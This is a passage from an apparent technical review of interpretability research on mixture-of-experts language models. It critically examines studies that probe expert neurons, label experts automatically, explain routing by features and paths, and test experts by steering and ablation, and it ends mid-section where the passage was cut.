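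A high score at k = 1 doesn't prove that a neuron has a single meaning either. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to compound terms such as "social security" but not to other phrases containing "social" or "security". They found many that separated the two sets almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text these neurons also responded to a great variety of unrelated phrases. A probe tests only whether a neuron distinguishes the two sets of tokens the researcher collected.

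### Expert neurons compared with dense neurons

Herbst and colleagues probed six MoE models and six dense ones for 58 concepts. Sixteen were parts of speech, 12 were elements of LaTeX such as subscripts and numerators, 20 were elements of computer code such as loops and function definitions, and 10 were surface properties such as capital letters and digits. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without. They used seven values of k, doubling from 1 to 64.

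For each concept and value of k, they trained a probe on every layer of the dense models and on every expert in every layer of the MoE models, then reported the best result. For each expert, they used only the tokens that the router had sent to it.

Probes did better on MoE neurons than on dense-model neurons for nearly every concept in all four categories. When a probe could use only one neuron (k = 1), the best expert often had a near-perfect F1 score, while the dense models scored lower. The gap narrowed as k rose. Scores also varied less between concepts in the MoE models, whereas the dense models represented some concepts poorly.

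Herbst and colleagues paired models with similar numbers of active parameters, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B and the dense Qwen3-4B. The MoE model in each pair still has many more parameters in total, which could explain its cleaner neurons. To check this, they compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family. Both have about 7 billion parameters, but OLMoE uses only about 1 billion per token. OLMoE still scored higher.

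The scores also rose as routing became sparser. Mixtral, which runs 25% of its experts on a token, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%. Herbst and colleagues draw on the toy models of Chaudhari and colleagues to predict that sparser routing reduces superposition, and they take these scores as support for that prediction in full-scale models. They suggest that models with very sparse routing may approach monosemanticity, though they do not claim that experts are entirely monosemantic.

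*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) repeats the procedure with concepts related to adapting a model to individual users and again reports a large advantage for MoE models at k = 1. It selects the best expert and filters tokens in the same way, so it cannot show whether those two choices contribute to the advantage.

### Choosing the best of thousands of experts

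Reporting the best expert gives MoE models many more chances to score well than dense models. The table covers the four MoE models in the study that have no shared experts. The number of test tokens is calculated as if the router spread tokens evenly. Each dense layer had 1,250 test tokens.

| MoE model | Experts selected per token | Experts searched | Test tokens per expert | Dense partner | Layers searched |
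|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 256 | 312 | Pythia-12B | 36 |
| OLMoE | 12.5% | 1,024 | 156 | OLMo-1B | 16 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.5% | 768 | 156 | Ministral-3-3B | 26 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.3% | 6,144 | 78 | Qwen3-4B | 36 |

Some of this advantage is legitimate, because if an MoE model has more components and one of them holds a concept cleanly, an investigator can find and use it. But the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high, because picking the highest favours lucky results. Scoring the chosen component on tokens not used to choose it would remove this bias. Herbst and colleagues appear to have used the same held-out tokens to choose the best expert and to score it. The personalisation study, which follows their procedure, describes choosing the expert by its accuracy on the test tokens.

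If every probe on Qwen3-30B-A3B had a true accuracy of 90% and the probes made their errors independently, each would have a 0.9⁷⁸, or about 0.03%, chance of classifying all 78 test tokens correctly. With 6,144 probes, the chance that at least one would do so is about 80%, so the best reported score would probably be perfect. Under the same assumptions, the best of Qwen3-4B's 36 probes would typically get about 92% of its 1,250 tokens right. The actual bias from reporting the best probe is probably smaller, since many experts' probes will be less accurate than this and their errors will overlap.

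The comparison with OLMo-7B does not remove this concern, because it rules out total parameter count as the explanation but not the number of candidates. The search covers 1,024 experts in OLMoE and 32 layers in OLMo-7B. Each expert has 1,024 neurons, so the search covers about 1.05 million neurons in OLMoE, compared with about 350,000 in OLMo-7B.

The size of the gap at k = 1 does not answer the objection, even though Herbst and colleagues selected the best component in the same way at every k. Scores cannot exceed 1, and both kinds of model came close to that limit with more neurons, so selection had little room to raise their scores further.

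### Probing only the tokens an expert receives

Herbst and colleagues excluded the other tokens to measure how an expert represents the inputs it processes. This is reasonable, since a neuron cannot cause confusion about a token it never runs on. However, the router may already have done much of the classification before the probe starts.

If an expert receives 40% of the tokens with a concept and 5% of those without it, then 1,000 of the original 2,500 tokens with the concept remain, and 125 of the 2,500 without it. A classifier that ignores the neurons and always answers "yes" has a precision of 1,000/1,125 ≈ 0.89 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 0.94. On a dense layer, where the classes are still balanced, the same classifier scores only 0.67. The search for the best score would therefore tend to pick experts with this kind of imbalance. Gurnee and colleagues also calculated the Matthews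 correlation coefficient, which is set to zero for a constant answer. Reporting it for the filtered tokens would show how much the imbalance affects the results.

The filter also changes what recall means. If only 200 of the 2,500 LaTeX subscripts reach an expert, one of its neurons can have perfect recall while detecting 8% of the subscripts. A neuron in a dense layer has to detect all 2,500 for the same score. The expert's result therefore means that the neuron indicates whether a token is a subscript if the expert runs on that token. It doesn't mean that the model keeps its representation of subscripts in that neuron.

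Herbst and colleagues counted how many experts in a layer came within 95% of the best score for a concept. In both OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, some cases had more than 30 such experts. The best expert is therefore not always an outlier, although class imbalance could also produce many high scores. If the high scores are genuine, the concept is spread over many experts, which makes it harder to attribute to any one of them.

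Further controls would separate the effect of MoE training from these advantages. Researchers could choose the best expert on one set of tokens and score it on another, rebalance the classes after filtering, and test the dense model on exactly the tokens the expert received. They could also divide each dense layer into random groups of neurons, so that both models had the same number of candidates. None of these controls would require training a new language model.

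Without them, the study gives good evidence that single neurons in experts often distinguish familiar concepts among the tokens those experts receive. It gives weaker evidence that they outperform dense neurons by the reported margin. The trend with routing sparsity is the least certain finding, because a model with sparser routing usually has more experts to search and fewer test tokens for each. Its router also has more scope to separate the classes in advance. The trend rests on only six MoE models, which differ in training data, size and expert width.

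### Labelling an expert automatically

Herbst and colleagues reasoned that if an expert's neurons are fairly clean and the router sends it related tokens, the expert as a whole may have one describable role. They tested this on every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, more than 1,000 experts in total.

They ran the models on 2 million tokens of the Pile, in sequences of 32 tokens, and gave each sequence a score for each expert:

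score(s, Eᵢ) = largest value of gᵢ(x)‖Eᵢ(x)‖ over the tokens x in sequence s

This score is the length of the longest vector the expert added to the stream at any token in the sequence. They kept the 40 highest-scoring sequences for each expert.

Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the language model used as the explainer, then received 20 of the 40 sequences, with the expert's tokens marked and up to five of the strongest listed separately. For each listed token, it also received the three vocabulary tokens whose scores the expert's output raised most, a readout called the logit lens. It used this information to write a label of 3 to 12 words.

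The same language model scored the labels. It received each label with ten of the expert's remaining high-scoring sequences and ten sequences in which other experts from the same layer were active, and classified which sequences fitted the label. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, and labels for Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9.

With ten examples of each kind, a scorer that always answers "yes" gets 0.67, so 0.8 is a more modest result than it may look. The examples also come from the extreme end of each expert's activity. An OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens if the load is even, while its 40 best sequences contain at most 1,280 tokens, about 0.5% as many. Extreme examples can be misleading. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that was responding to part of German words beginning with "Schönhe" in 16 of its 20 strongest examples, but it also responded to many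 unrelated phrases. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy and colleagues tested the same labelling method with more ordinary examples, a stricter scorer, and 15% positives instead of half. The method's average F1 score on OLMoE was only 0.31, compared with 0.26 for always answering "yes".

Some labels are too vague to identify an expert. In layer 4 of ERNIE, one expert is labelled "Mid-word tokens within proper nouns, scientific terms, and specialized identifiers". Another expert in that layer has almost the same label, except that it mentions technical terms and URLs. Other labels combine unrelated things, such as the word "for" and digits in mathematical expressions.

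Herbst and colleagues examined five labels that scored badly and mostly attribute the low scores to overfitting by the explainer. After seeing words such as "defeat" and "prevail", the explainer wrote that one expert in OLMoE's last layer predicts verbs of achievement and overcoming. The expert also promoted ordinary verbs such as "call" and "raise", so the scorer accepted only one of the ten positive examples, giving a precision of 1, a recall of 0.1 and an F1 score of 0.18.

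Another low score is harder to blame on the explainer alone. The explainer described an expert in layer 11 as completing common abbreviations, because 11 of the 20 examples involved "i.e.". The other nine included the beginnings of "Answers" and "jungle", file paths and web addresses. A better label for all of these might be "completing a string from its first characters", but the expert may also have several functions. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating labels as tentative summaries and checking them with further tests, including ablations.

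### The trigger-and-target test

A label might describe an expert's examples well even if the expert has little to do with the model's predictions. To test this, Herbst and colleagues selected ten random experts in each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE. Using only each expert's label, Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote 20 short texts per expert, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each text had a trigger, where the expert should run, and a target, the word it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room".

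They then ranked the layer's experts by direct logit attribution, which measures how far each expert's output vector pointed towards the target. On most of the matched texts, the expert was among the top eight contributors, and sometimes it was first. As a control, they used texts written for other experts in the same layer. The router did not select the expert on 80% of these.

OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts, so it leaves an average expert out 87.5% of the time. The control result of 80% is therefore less striking than it appears, since it is about what one would expect for texts unrelated to the expert. Only eight experts run, so being among the top eight just means being selected. Together, the two results show that an expert runs much more often on texts that fit its label than on texts that don't, which is useful evidence that labels predict routing on new text. Only an expert's position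 within the top eight gives any evidence about its influence on the target word.

Herbst and colleagues go further and write that the test confirms the true causal mechanics of the model. Direct logit attribution can't establish this, because it measures contributions in an ordinary run without changing anything in the model. If a later layer cancels what an expert added to the target's score, the method still credits the expert with the full contribution, even though ablating the expert might not change the prediction.

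*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) studies this kind of erasure in a four-layer transformer. It looks for later components that write in the opposite direction to an earlier attention head, then tests whether they are responding to that head by setting the head's output to zero on the path to them and observing how their behaviour changes. The risk of erasure is greater for layers 4 and 9 of OLMoE than for layer 14, because more layers follow them.

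Other experts may also do the same work. In layer 9, which both studies tested, Engmann and colleagues found that removing seven of the eight selected experts changed the average loss only slightly. Their tokens came from ordinary text rather than texts that matched a label, so a specialized expert could still matter on its own subject. Ablating the 30 labelled experts on their matched texts would test this directly.

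### Four proposed roles

Herbst and colleagues use the labels to propose four roles for experts. They present these roles as a loose hierarchy that follows the depth of the network, from assembling words, through syntax and subject knowledge, to enforcing correct formatting.

| Role | Example | Where it is active | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphological | OLMoE layer 1, expert 57 | Chemical and biological word endings, such as "amine" in "glutamine" | Fragments that continue rare technical words |
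| Syntactic | ERNIE layer 15, expert 0 | Conjunctions, such as "and" in "boots and the like" | Likely continuations, such as "like" and "alike" |
| Semantic | OLMoE layer 4, expert 3 | Patents and legal documents | "patents", "applications", "inventor" |
| Operational | OLMoE layer 15, expert 17 | Mathematical formulas in LaTeX | Closing brackets |

The hierarchy is only approximate. The subject-knowledge example comes from the fifth of OLMoE's 16 layers (numbered from 0), although Herbst and colleagues say that such experts occur mostly in the middle and later layers. The categories are also based on reading the labels, and the researchers do not report how many experts fall into each.

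The LaTeX expert has the clearest role, and its label had a perfect F1 score. It runs on many kinds of token within formulas, including variables, formatting commands and punctuation, and is most active on single-letter symbols. It promotes a much narrower set of tokens, mainly the brackets that close nested expressions.

Some experts are narrow in subject as well. Expert 59 in layer 14 of OLMoE promotes role-playing game vocabulary, such as "raid", "dungeon" and "spell". It mostly processes connecting words like "and", "of" and "into" in passages where these terms are likely to follow. A researcher who listed only the words it processes would probably conclude that the expert handles function words. Expert 12 in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B is active on descriptions of Iranian provinces, counties and districts, and promotes place names and phrases from census reports.

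### Measuring how narrow an expert's output is

To check the roles without relying on written labels, Herbst and colleagues measured how far each expert differs from the rest of its layer. They first grouped the vocabulary into clusters by the similarity of the vectors that the model uses to score tokens. They did this five times, with 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 clusters. For each expert they then calculated P, the share of tokens in each cluster, and compared it with Q, the average of these shares over all experts in the layer:

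score = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of P(c) log₂(P(c)/M(c)) over the clusters c. The score, called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the expert matches the layer average and 1 if the two have no clusters in common. A small sample can look specialised by chance, so the researchers subtracted the score expected from drawing the same number of tokens at random from the layer average. They calculated one version from the tokens the router sends to the expert and another from the tokens the expert's output promotes.

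Suppose a vocabulary has four clusters (bees, beetles, loans and taxes) and the layer promotes them equally. An expert that equally promotes only words about bees and taxes scores 0.31. If the researcher merges the clusters into insects and economics, its score falls to 0, because it promotes both subjects equally, as the layer does. An expert that equally promotes only words about bees and beetles scores 0.31 with either set of clusters. So an expert with a narrow but mixed output should score much higher with fine clusters, while an expert in a broad subject should already score well with coarse ones.

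In OLMoE, the scores for promoted tokens rose sharply in the late layers and were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues conclude that late experts perform narrow tasks rather than cover broad subjects. The scores for routed tokens peaked early in the network and again, more strongly, in the middle layers.

The difference between fine and coarse clusters is weaker evidence than it seems. Merging clusters can never raise this kind of divergence, so finer clusters tend to give higher scores for any expert, though not always, because the five sets of clusters do not nest exactly. The low scores with ten clusters are better evidence, but those clusters need not correspond to subjects. One of the ten consists of word stems such as "analys" and "synth", while the examples that resemble subjects, economics and computing, come from the set of 1,000. An expert in economics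 could therefore score low with ten clusters and high with 1,000, just as a narrow task specialist would.

*SAE Interprets MoE* makes the related criticism that Herbst and colleagues set the five cluster counts by hand, so their score can only identify the best of those five resolutions and may miss the model's own level of detail. Herbst and colleagues also acknowledge that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, so part of the increase with depth may come from the lens becoming more reliable rather than from experts becoming narrower.

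The measure is more convincing for individual experts, where the two versions can show whether the input or the output is specialised:

| OLMoE expert | Routed tokens, 10 clusters | Routed tokens, 5,000 clusters | Promoted tokens, 10 clusters | Promoted tokens, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets (layer 15, expert 17) | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games (layer 14, expert 59) | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
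| Asian and African names (layer 9, expert 60) | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The first two experts receive a broad mix of tokens and promote a narrow set, while the expert for names does the reverse. Its label, "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", had an F1 score of 0.88. Herbst and colleagues studied it more closely and found that it responds to fragments such as "iy" and "aw" inside names and promotes similar-looking fragments. They concluded that it detects patterns of letters, not the meaning or origin of a name. So despite its high score, the label was a better description of which tokens the expert runs on than of what the expert does.

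## Explaining routing by fine-grained features and by paths

A short label may describe an expert badly because the expert has several unrelated jobs. In the October 2026 version of *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde argue that experts generally work this way and present a method, also named RouterInterp, for describing all of an expert's jobs together. Other researchers look for meaning in the sequence of experts that a token passes through, rather than in single experts.

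### Two hypotheses about specialisation

Lasy and colleagues use the term micro-domains for fine-grained categories of text, such as anatomy, diseases and procedures within medical text. Text contains far more micro-domains than a layer has experts, so some experts must serve several. Under the domain specialisation hypothesis, an expert's micro-domains resemble each other and form one coherent domain, while under the superposed specialisation hypothesis they are largely unrelated. The word "superposed" refers to superposition, in which unrelated features share neurons.

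The hypothesis concerns routing, not the neurons inside an expert, so it does not conflict with the probing results of Herbst and colleagues. An expert could serve ten unrelated micro-domains and still have a separate neuron for each. The hypothesis is also compatible with a linear router. Suppose features a, b and c have perpendicular directions of length 1, and an expert's router vector is a + b. A token with only a or only b scores 1, and a token with only c scores 0, so the expert serves two unrelated features.

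### Interference and load balancing as causes

Lasy and colleagues give two reasons to expect superposed specialisation. The first applies Elhage and colleagues' account of superposition to experts. If two micro-domains rarely occur together, one expert can serve both with little interference, so training should favour putting dissimilar micro-domains in the same expert.

This leaves out the benefits of grouping similar inputs. An expert that handles both anatomy and diseases might use some of the same neurons for both. An expert also processes one token at a time, so two medical micro-domains interfere only if both are active in the same token's vector, not just in the same document. If interference dominated, an expert's features should be less related to each other than randomly selected features, which researchers can measure.

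The second reason is load balancing, which spreads each subject over many experts if a batch covers only a few subjects. This effect depends on how many tokens training balances the load over, which Qiu and colleagues found was often just a few sequences. Lasy and colleagues note that OLMoE's batches of 4 million tokens are less than a millionth of its training data, but a batch of that size can still cover many subjects.

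Falke and colleagues' results for languages support the premise that balancing over few tokens makes experts less specialised. However, an expert's jobs can still be related when each subject is spread over many experts. For example, the router could divide code by grammatical role and send the punctuation of every subject to one expert, which would then have a coherent job without specialising in a subject. A direct test would compare two models that differ only in how many tokens the trainer balances the load over, and check whether each expert's jobs are less related in the model balanced over fewer tokens.

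### How RouterInterp finds an expert's features

RouterInterp uses features from a sparse autoencoder as stand-ins for micro-domains. For OLMoE, the autoencoder describes each token's vector with 32 active features from a set of 32,768. For gpt-oss-20b, it uses 64 or 128 from a set of 131,072.

The method then estimates how much each feature helps each expert to be among those that run. Selection is all or nothing, so Lasy and colleagues define a continuous quantity, the routing margin:

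mᵢ(x) = sᵢ(x) − τᵢ(x)

Here sᵢ is expert i's router score, and τᵢ is the k-th highest score among the other experts. Expert i runs if its score exceeds τᵢ, which makes its margin positive. In the earlier example, experts A to D had scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and two of them ran. B's threshold is C's score of 0.5, so B's margin is 0.5. C's threshold is B's score of 1.0, so C's margin is −0.5.

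The contribution of feature f to this margin is approximately

cᵢ,f = z_f d_f · ∇mᵢ(x)

where z_f is the feature's activation, d_f is its direction, and the gradient ∇mᵢ lists how the margin responds to each number in x. If the router acts directly on x, the gradient is expert i's router vector minus that of the expert that sets the threshold. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2, and its direction has a dot product of 0.6 with B's router vector and 0.2 with C's. It contributes 2 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.8 to B's margin. Without the feature, the margin would be −0.3, and C would run instead of B. The approximation ignores the possibility that removing a feature changes which expert sets the threshold.

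A feature that supports an expert equally on all tokens cannot explain why the expert runs on only some of them. RouterInterp therefore scores each feature by a difference:

Sᵢ,f = (average c⁺ᵢ,f when expert i runs) − (average c⁺ᵢ,f when it does not)

The plus sign means that negative contributions count as zero. The method assigns each feature to at most one expert, with preference for the highest score, and keeps up to 45 features per expert.

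For each feature, the method collects texts in which the feature is active and the expert runs, and hard negatives, in which the feature is active but the expert does not run. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, compares the two sets and writes one description of the expert, merging features that show the same pattern. The description of expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b lists words for injuries such as "bruised", code and legal citations, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

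The features capture much, but not all, of what determines routing. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, a classifier using the features predicted the selected experts with an average F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a classifier using the same number of the stream's largest values. In layer 16, where the autoencoder reconstructs the stream least accurately, the feature-based classifier scored lower than the other, at 0.44 compared with 0.56.

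### Counting clusters of features

To compare the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues took the top 20 features of each expert in one late layer of each model. A language model described each feature, and an algorithm grouped the descriptions by similarity into about 50 clusters. If each expert had a single domain, they reasoned, its features would all fall into one cluster. If the features fell at random into 50 equally large clusters, they would occupy an average of

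50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) ≈ 16.6

The actual averages were 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Lasy and colleagues conclude that experts serve many separate micro-domains but keep some thematic coherence.

A count of one is a very strict standard for a domain specialist. The router in gpt-oss-20b selects 4 of 32 experts. Even if it sent all the tokens from each cluster to the same four experts, each expert would serve on average 50 × 4/32 ≈ 6 clusters. Those six might be closely related, such as anatomy and diseases, but the test doesn't measure the distance between clusters. Giving each feature to only one expert could also raise the count, because an expert loses features that match another expert better, and weaker ones take their place on its list.

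The figure for random features may be wrong too, because real clusters differ in size. If five clusters held 70% of the features and the other 45 shared the rest equally, 20 random features would fall into only about 10 clusters. Shuffling the actual features among the experts would give a better baseline.

If 16.6 is roughly right, the result counts against the interference argument, because an expert's features are more related than a random selection, rather than less. Experts could be mixed just because there are too few of them. Individual cases support the superposed hypothesis more directly than the average does. For example, one expert handled C/C++ preprocessor directives as well as spices and herbs.

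### How well the descriptions predict routing

Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, tested the descriptions on 15 passages in which the expert ran and 85 in which it did not. The table gives the average F1 scores.

| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| One-sentence label from the strongest contributions | 0.38 | 0.31 |
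| RouterInterp description | 0.49 | 0.60 |

RouterInterp's advantage over one-sentence labels may come partly from length, since those labels have at most 12 words and its descriptions can fill a long paragraph. A closer comparison method, which used passages with high router scores and had no such word limit, scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b, so organising the examples by feature seems to help.

The descriptions are still often inaccurate. On gpt-oss-20b, RouterInterp had a recall of 0.64 and a precision of about 0.47, so the expert had not run in more than half of the passages that the scorer accepted. The scorer seems adequate. On 150 examples, it agreed with human raters 86% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

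### Why one-sentence labels score well elsewhere

Herbst and colleagues reported F1 scores above 0.8 for most of their one-sentence labels. The two studies tested their descriptions under very different conditions:

| | One-sentence labels | RouterInterp |
|---|---|---|
| Texts used to write the description | 20 of the expert's 40 strongest contributions | Texts for up to 45 features, with hard negatives |
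| Positive test examples | 10 more of the strongest contributions | 15 passages in which the expert ran |
| Negative test examples | 10 strong examples for other experts | 85 passages in which the expert never ran |
| Standard for a match | Rough fit to the label | Specific fit of a marked token in its context |
| Score for always answering "yes" | 0.67 | 0.26 |

A label scores well on the first test if it describes when an expert contributes most, and on the second if it covers every occasion when the expert runs, including those when it adds almost nothing to the stream. Suppose an expert closes LaTeX brackets in 10% of the passages where it runs, and makes its largest contributions there. The label "closes LaTeX brackets" could score 1 on the strongest examples, but over all the passages its recall would be 0.1 and its F1 score at most 0.18. In RouterInterp's test, 19% of the one-sentence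 labels for OLMoE were so narrow that they scored zero.

The negative examples also differ. Herbst and colleagues chose theirs for another expert's activity, but these passages probably also contain tokens on which the labelled expert ran. An OLMoE expert runs on about one token in eight, so if routing were even and independent from token to token, it would be absent from a whole 32-token passage only 0.875³² ≈ 1.4% of the time. RouterInterp's negatives contain no tokens on which the labelled expert ran, but if its passages are about as long, they come from unusual text.

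Both results can be right, because an expert may have one recognisable function when it contributes strongly and many unrelated ones when it contributes weakly.

An experiment could check this by sorting all the tokens an expert processes into ten bands by the size of the expert's contribution. Researchers would write both kinds of description at the same length, then test them on every band with the same proportion of positives and the same hard negatives. If the one-sentence labels worked only in the top band, the expert would have one main function and a mixture of minor ones. If they failed even in the top band, their original scores probably came from an easy test. If they worked in every band, the superposed hypothesis would be wrong for those experts.

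Removing the expert's output in each band would also show whether that band affects the model's answers. If removals in the lower bands had no effect, the minor jobs would help explain the router but not what the model wrote.

### Mixed experts that favour a domain

A mixed expert can still lean towards a broad domain. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* finds the most important neurons for mathematics, medicine, code and other kinds of text, and keeps those that are important for only one kind. It then divides each domain's share of these neurons in an expert by its share in the layer to get the expert's enrichment for that domain. If mathematics accounts for 10% of them in the layer but 30% in one expert, that expert's enrichment for mathematics is 3.

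Across six models, the experts significantly enriched for a domain made up 13–23% of a layer's experts on average, but held 66–83% of the domain's exclusive neurons. The router also selected them more often on their own domain, where their share of selections was 4 to 26 percentage points higher than on others.

Some of this link is built in, because a neuron's importance depends partly on how often its expert runs. After the researchers corrected for that, the median correlation between enrichment and routing preference fell to 0.16–0.38 but remained positive in every model. This would explain why some studies find domain preferences while others find experts that serve every domain.

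### Reading the path instead of the expert

Looking at experts across layers can remove some of the ambiguity of a mixed expert. Suppose an expert in layer 8 handles tokens about injuries and resistors, and one in layer 9 handles tokens about injuries and brand names. A token that goes through both is probably about an injury. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) therefore argue that the natural unit of explanation is the path, the sequence of experts that a token passes through.

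They begin by splitting each token's vector h into a part that the router can use and a part that it cannot:

h = h_visible + h_blind, where R h_blind = 0

R is the router's matrix. In the earlier example with router vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the state (2, 5) has the visible part (2, 0) and the blind part (0, 5). The selected experts process both parts.

Ye and colleagues trained probes on both parts in six models. Probes on the visible part predicted the current layer's top-ranked expert about 99% of the time, but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. Probes on the blind part predicted the next layer's top-ranked expert 65–75% of the time. They conclude that experts turn the blind content of one layer into the routing signal for the next. Language, token identity and position were mostly in the blind part, especially in the middle layers. This is consistent with Bandarkar and colleagues'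 finding that translations use similar experts in those layers.

However, the blind part is much larger than the visible part, so a probe has many more dimensions to use there. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the visible part has at most 128 dimensions and the blind part has at least 1,920. Repeating the tests with 128 randomly chosen directions would show how much of the difference in results is due to size.

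Ye and colleagues studied paths by running gpt-oss-20b on about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text. They recorded each token's top-ranked expert in layers 8 to 16 and grouped tokens that had the same sequence of experts. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained brand names, including Adidas, McDonald and the Chinese name for Lenovo.

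They also tested whether the visible part was responsible for such groups. They clustered the visible part, the blind part and the whole vector separately in each layer, then grouped tokens that followed the same sequence of clusters. Automated scoring rated at least 95% of the groups interpretable in all three cases. But groups from the blind part mostly repeated one word, with an average of 1.1 different tokens in a sample of ten, and groups from the whole vector averaged 1.4. Groups from the visible part averaged 4.3 and brought together different words with a related function.

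This supports the claim that paths reflect more than token identity. It does not directly show that paths have clearer meanings than experts, because the comparison did not score single experts in the same way. Requiring tokens to share the same expert in each of nine layers will also narrow almost any group. With 32 experts per layer, there are 32⁹ (about 35 trillion) possible paths. Ye and colleagues do not report what share of tokens fell into coherent groups. The path also leaves out three of the four experts that run in each layer.

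### How often paths repeat

In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) found paths that mainly handled punctuation, people's names, verbs of speech or expressions of time. They say tokens are concentrated in a small fraction of the possible paths. Their 24-layer model has 16 experts per layer, which allows about 10²⁹ paths even if only the top-ranked expert in each layer is counted.

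Any sample of text would cover a tiny fraction of that number. The entropy of the paths, a measure of their variety, was 22.2 bits over about 7 million tokens. If every token had its own path, the entropy would be log₂(7 million) ≈ 22.7 bits. So most complete paths probably occurred only once or a few times, too rarely for anyone to label them. A usable explanation would need shorter stretches of layers, as in Ye and colleagues' study, or groups of similar paths.

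A word or symbol can take different paths when it is used differently. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Ye and colleagues plotted visibly different paths for a colon in a Python type annotation, before a list and in a clock time. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". At three successive steps, the two uses shared 14%, 14% and 33% of their experts. This result comes from a single pair of phrases in a specially designed model.

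### Forcing tokens onto a path

An intervention can test whether a path affects what the model writes. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) built a target path for a concept by taking, in each layer, the expert that the router most often ranked first for the concept's example tokens. They added 8 to the router score of each expert on the path and let the router choose the other experts as usual. For comparison, they gave the same boost to randomly chosen experts.

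In Qwen3-30B-A3B, forcing the colon of a type annotation onto the path that colons in clock times take raised the share of digits in the generated text from 9% to 79%. A random path gave 2%. Steering only the first four tokens still gave 60%, probably because each digit the model writes makes further digits more likely.

Paths built around a topic had much less effect on the text. A path built from Chinese words about religion made English religious words about seven times as likely as a random path did, but only raised their probability from 0.12% to 0.83%. The path for money also made money words more likely, but the model did not write about money more often. Of the nine concepts, only religion and money showed a strong effect.

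The boost also raised the chosen experts' average routing weight to about 0.96, compared with 0.42 for an expert that the router ranks first by itself. At a nominal weight of 0.42, the religion path still made religious words 3.5 times as likely as in an ordinary run, but at 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. The choice of experts therefore matters, but Athmaram and colleagues found an effect only when those experts contributed heavily to the layer's output.

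The religion path raised the probability of religious words to 3.2 times the random-path level in Qwen1.5-MoE and 1.3 times in OLMoE, but lowered it to 0.2 times in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. These experiments show that forcing a path can be enough to change an output, but not that the model depends on that path in ordinary use. When Athmaram and colleagues removed one naturally selected expert from a path, this did not reliably weaken the concept more than removing a comparable expert did. They have not yet tested removing a whole path.

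## Removing and replacing experts to test their effect

Forcing a token through chosen experts shows how those experts can affect an output. To find out whether an ordinary output depended on an expert, researchers have to remove or replace one that the router selected without intervention. Removing one expert usually changes very little, but a few are indispensable. Removing or replacing an expert also often changes which experts later layers use.

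### An audit of four routing statistics

Engineers often choose which experts to prune using statistics collected over a large body of text. Engmann and colleagues tested whether four such statistics predict the damage from removing an expert at a particular token. The statistics were how often the router selects an expert, the expert's average routing weight when selected, the typical size of its activations, and how much its activations vary. They used OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen1.5-MoE, which selects 4 of 60 routed experts.

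They tested each statistic at five layers of each model, which makes 60 combinations. For each combination they took 200 token positions from Wikipedia text and did the following at each position:

1. Rank the selected experts by the statistic.
2. Set the output of the highest-ranked expert to zero and record the change in loss, Δℒ_high.
3. Restore that expert, do the same to the lowest-ranked one, and record Δℒ_low.
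4. Calculate Δℒ_high − Δℒ_low.

If a statistic identifies the experts that matter, these differences should be positive on average. Engmann and colleagues summarize them with Cohen's d, which is the average difference divided by their standard deviation. For example, if the differences average 0.02 and have a standard deviation of 0.1, d is 0.2.

Twenty tests per model would produce about one false positive at the usual 5% threshold. They therefore required a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, plus agreement from a second test that uses only ranks and so is less sensitive to extreme values. None of the 60 combinations met both requirements. The largest d was 0.222, for variation in activations in Qwen1.5-MoE's last layer, which passed the first test (p = 0.002) but failed the rank test (p = 0.036).

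With 200 positions, each d is uncertain by about ±0.14, so the tests could easily miss a weak effect. Engmann and colleagues argue that the signs are inconsistent across layers, as they would be if there were no effect. But 44 of the 60 values in their tables are positive. For activation size, 14 of 15 are positive, and the 15 values average 0.065. If the 15 tests were independent, the standard error of that average would be only 0.018, so activation size probably carries some information.

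An effect size of d = 0.065 is still too small to be useful. If the differences followed a normal distribution, removing the higher-ranked expert would do more damage about 53% of the time.

### The one surviving signal

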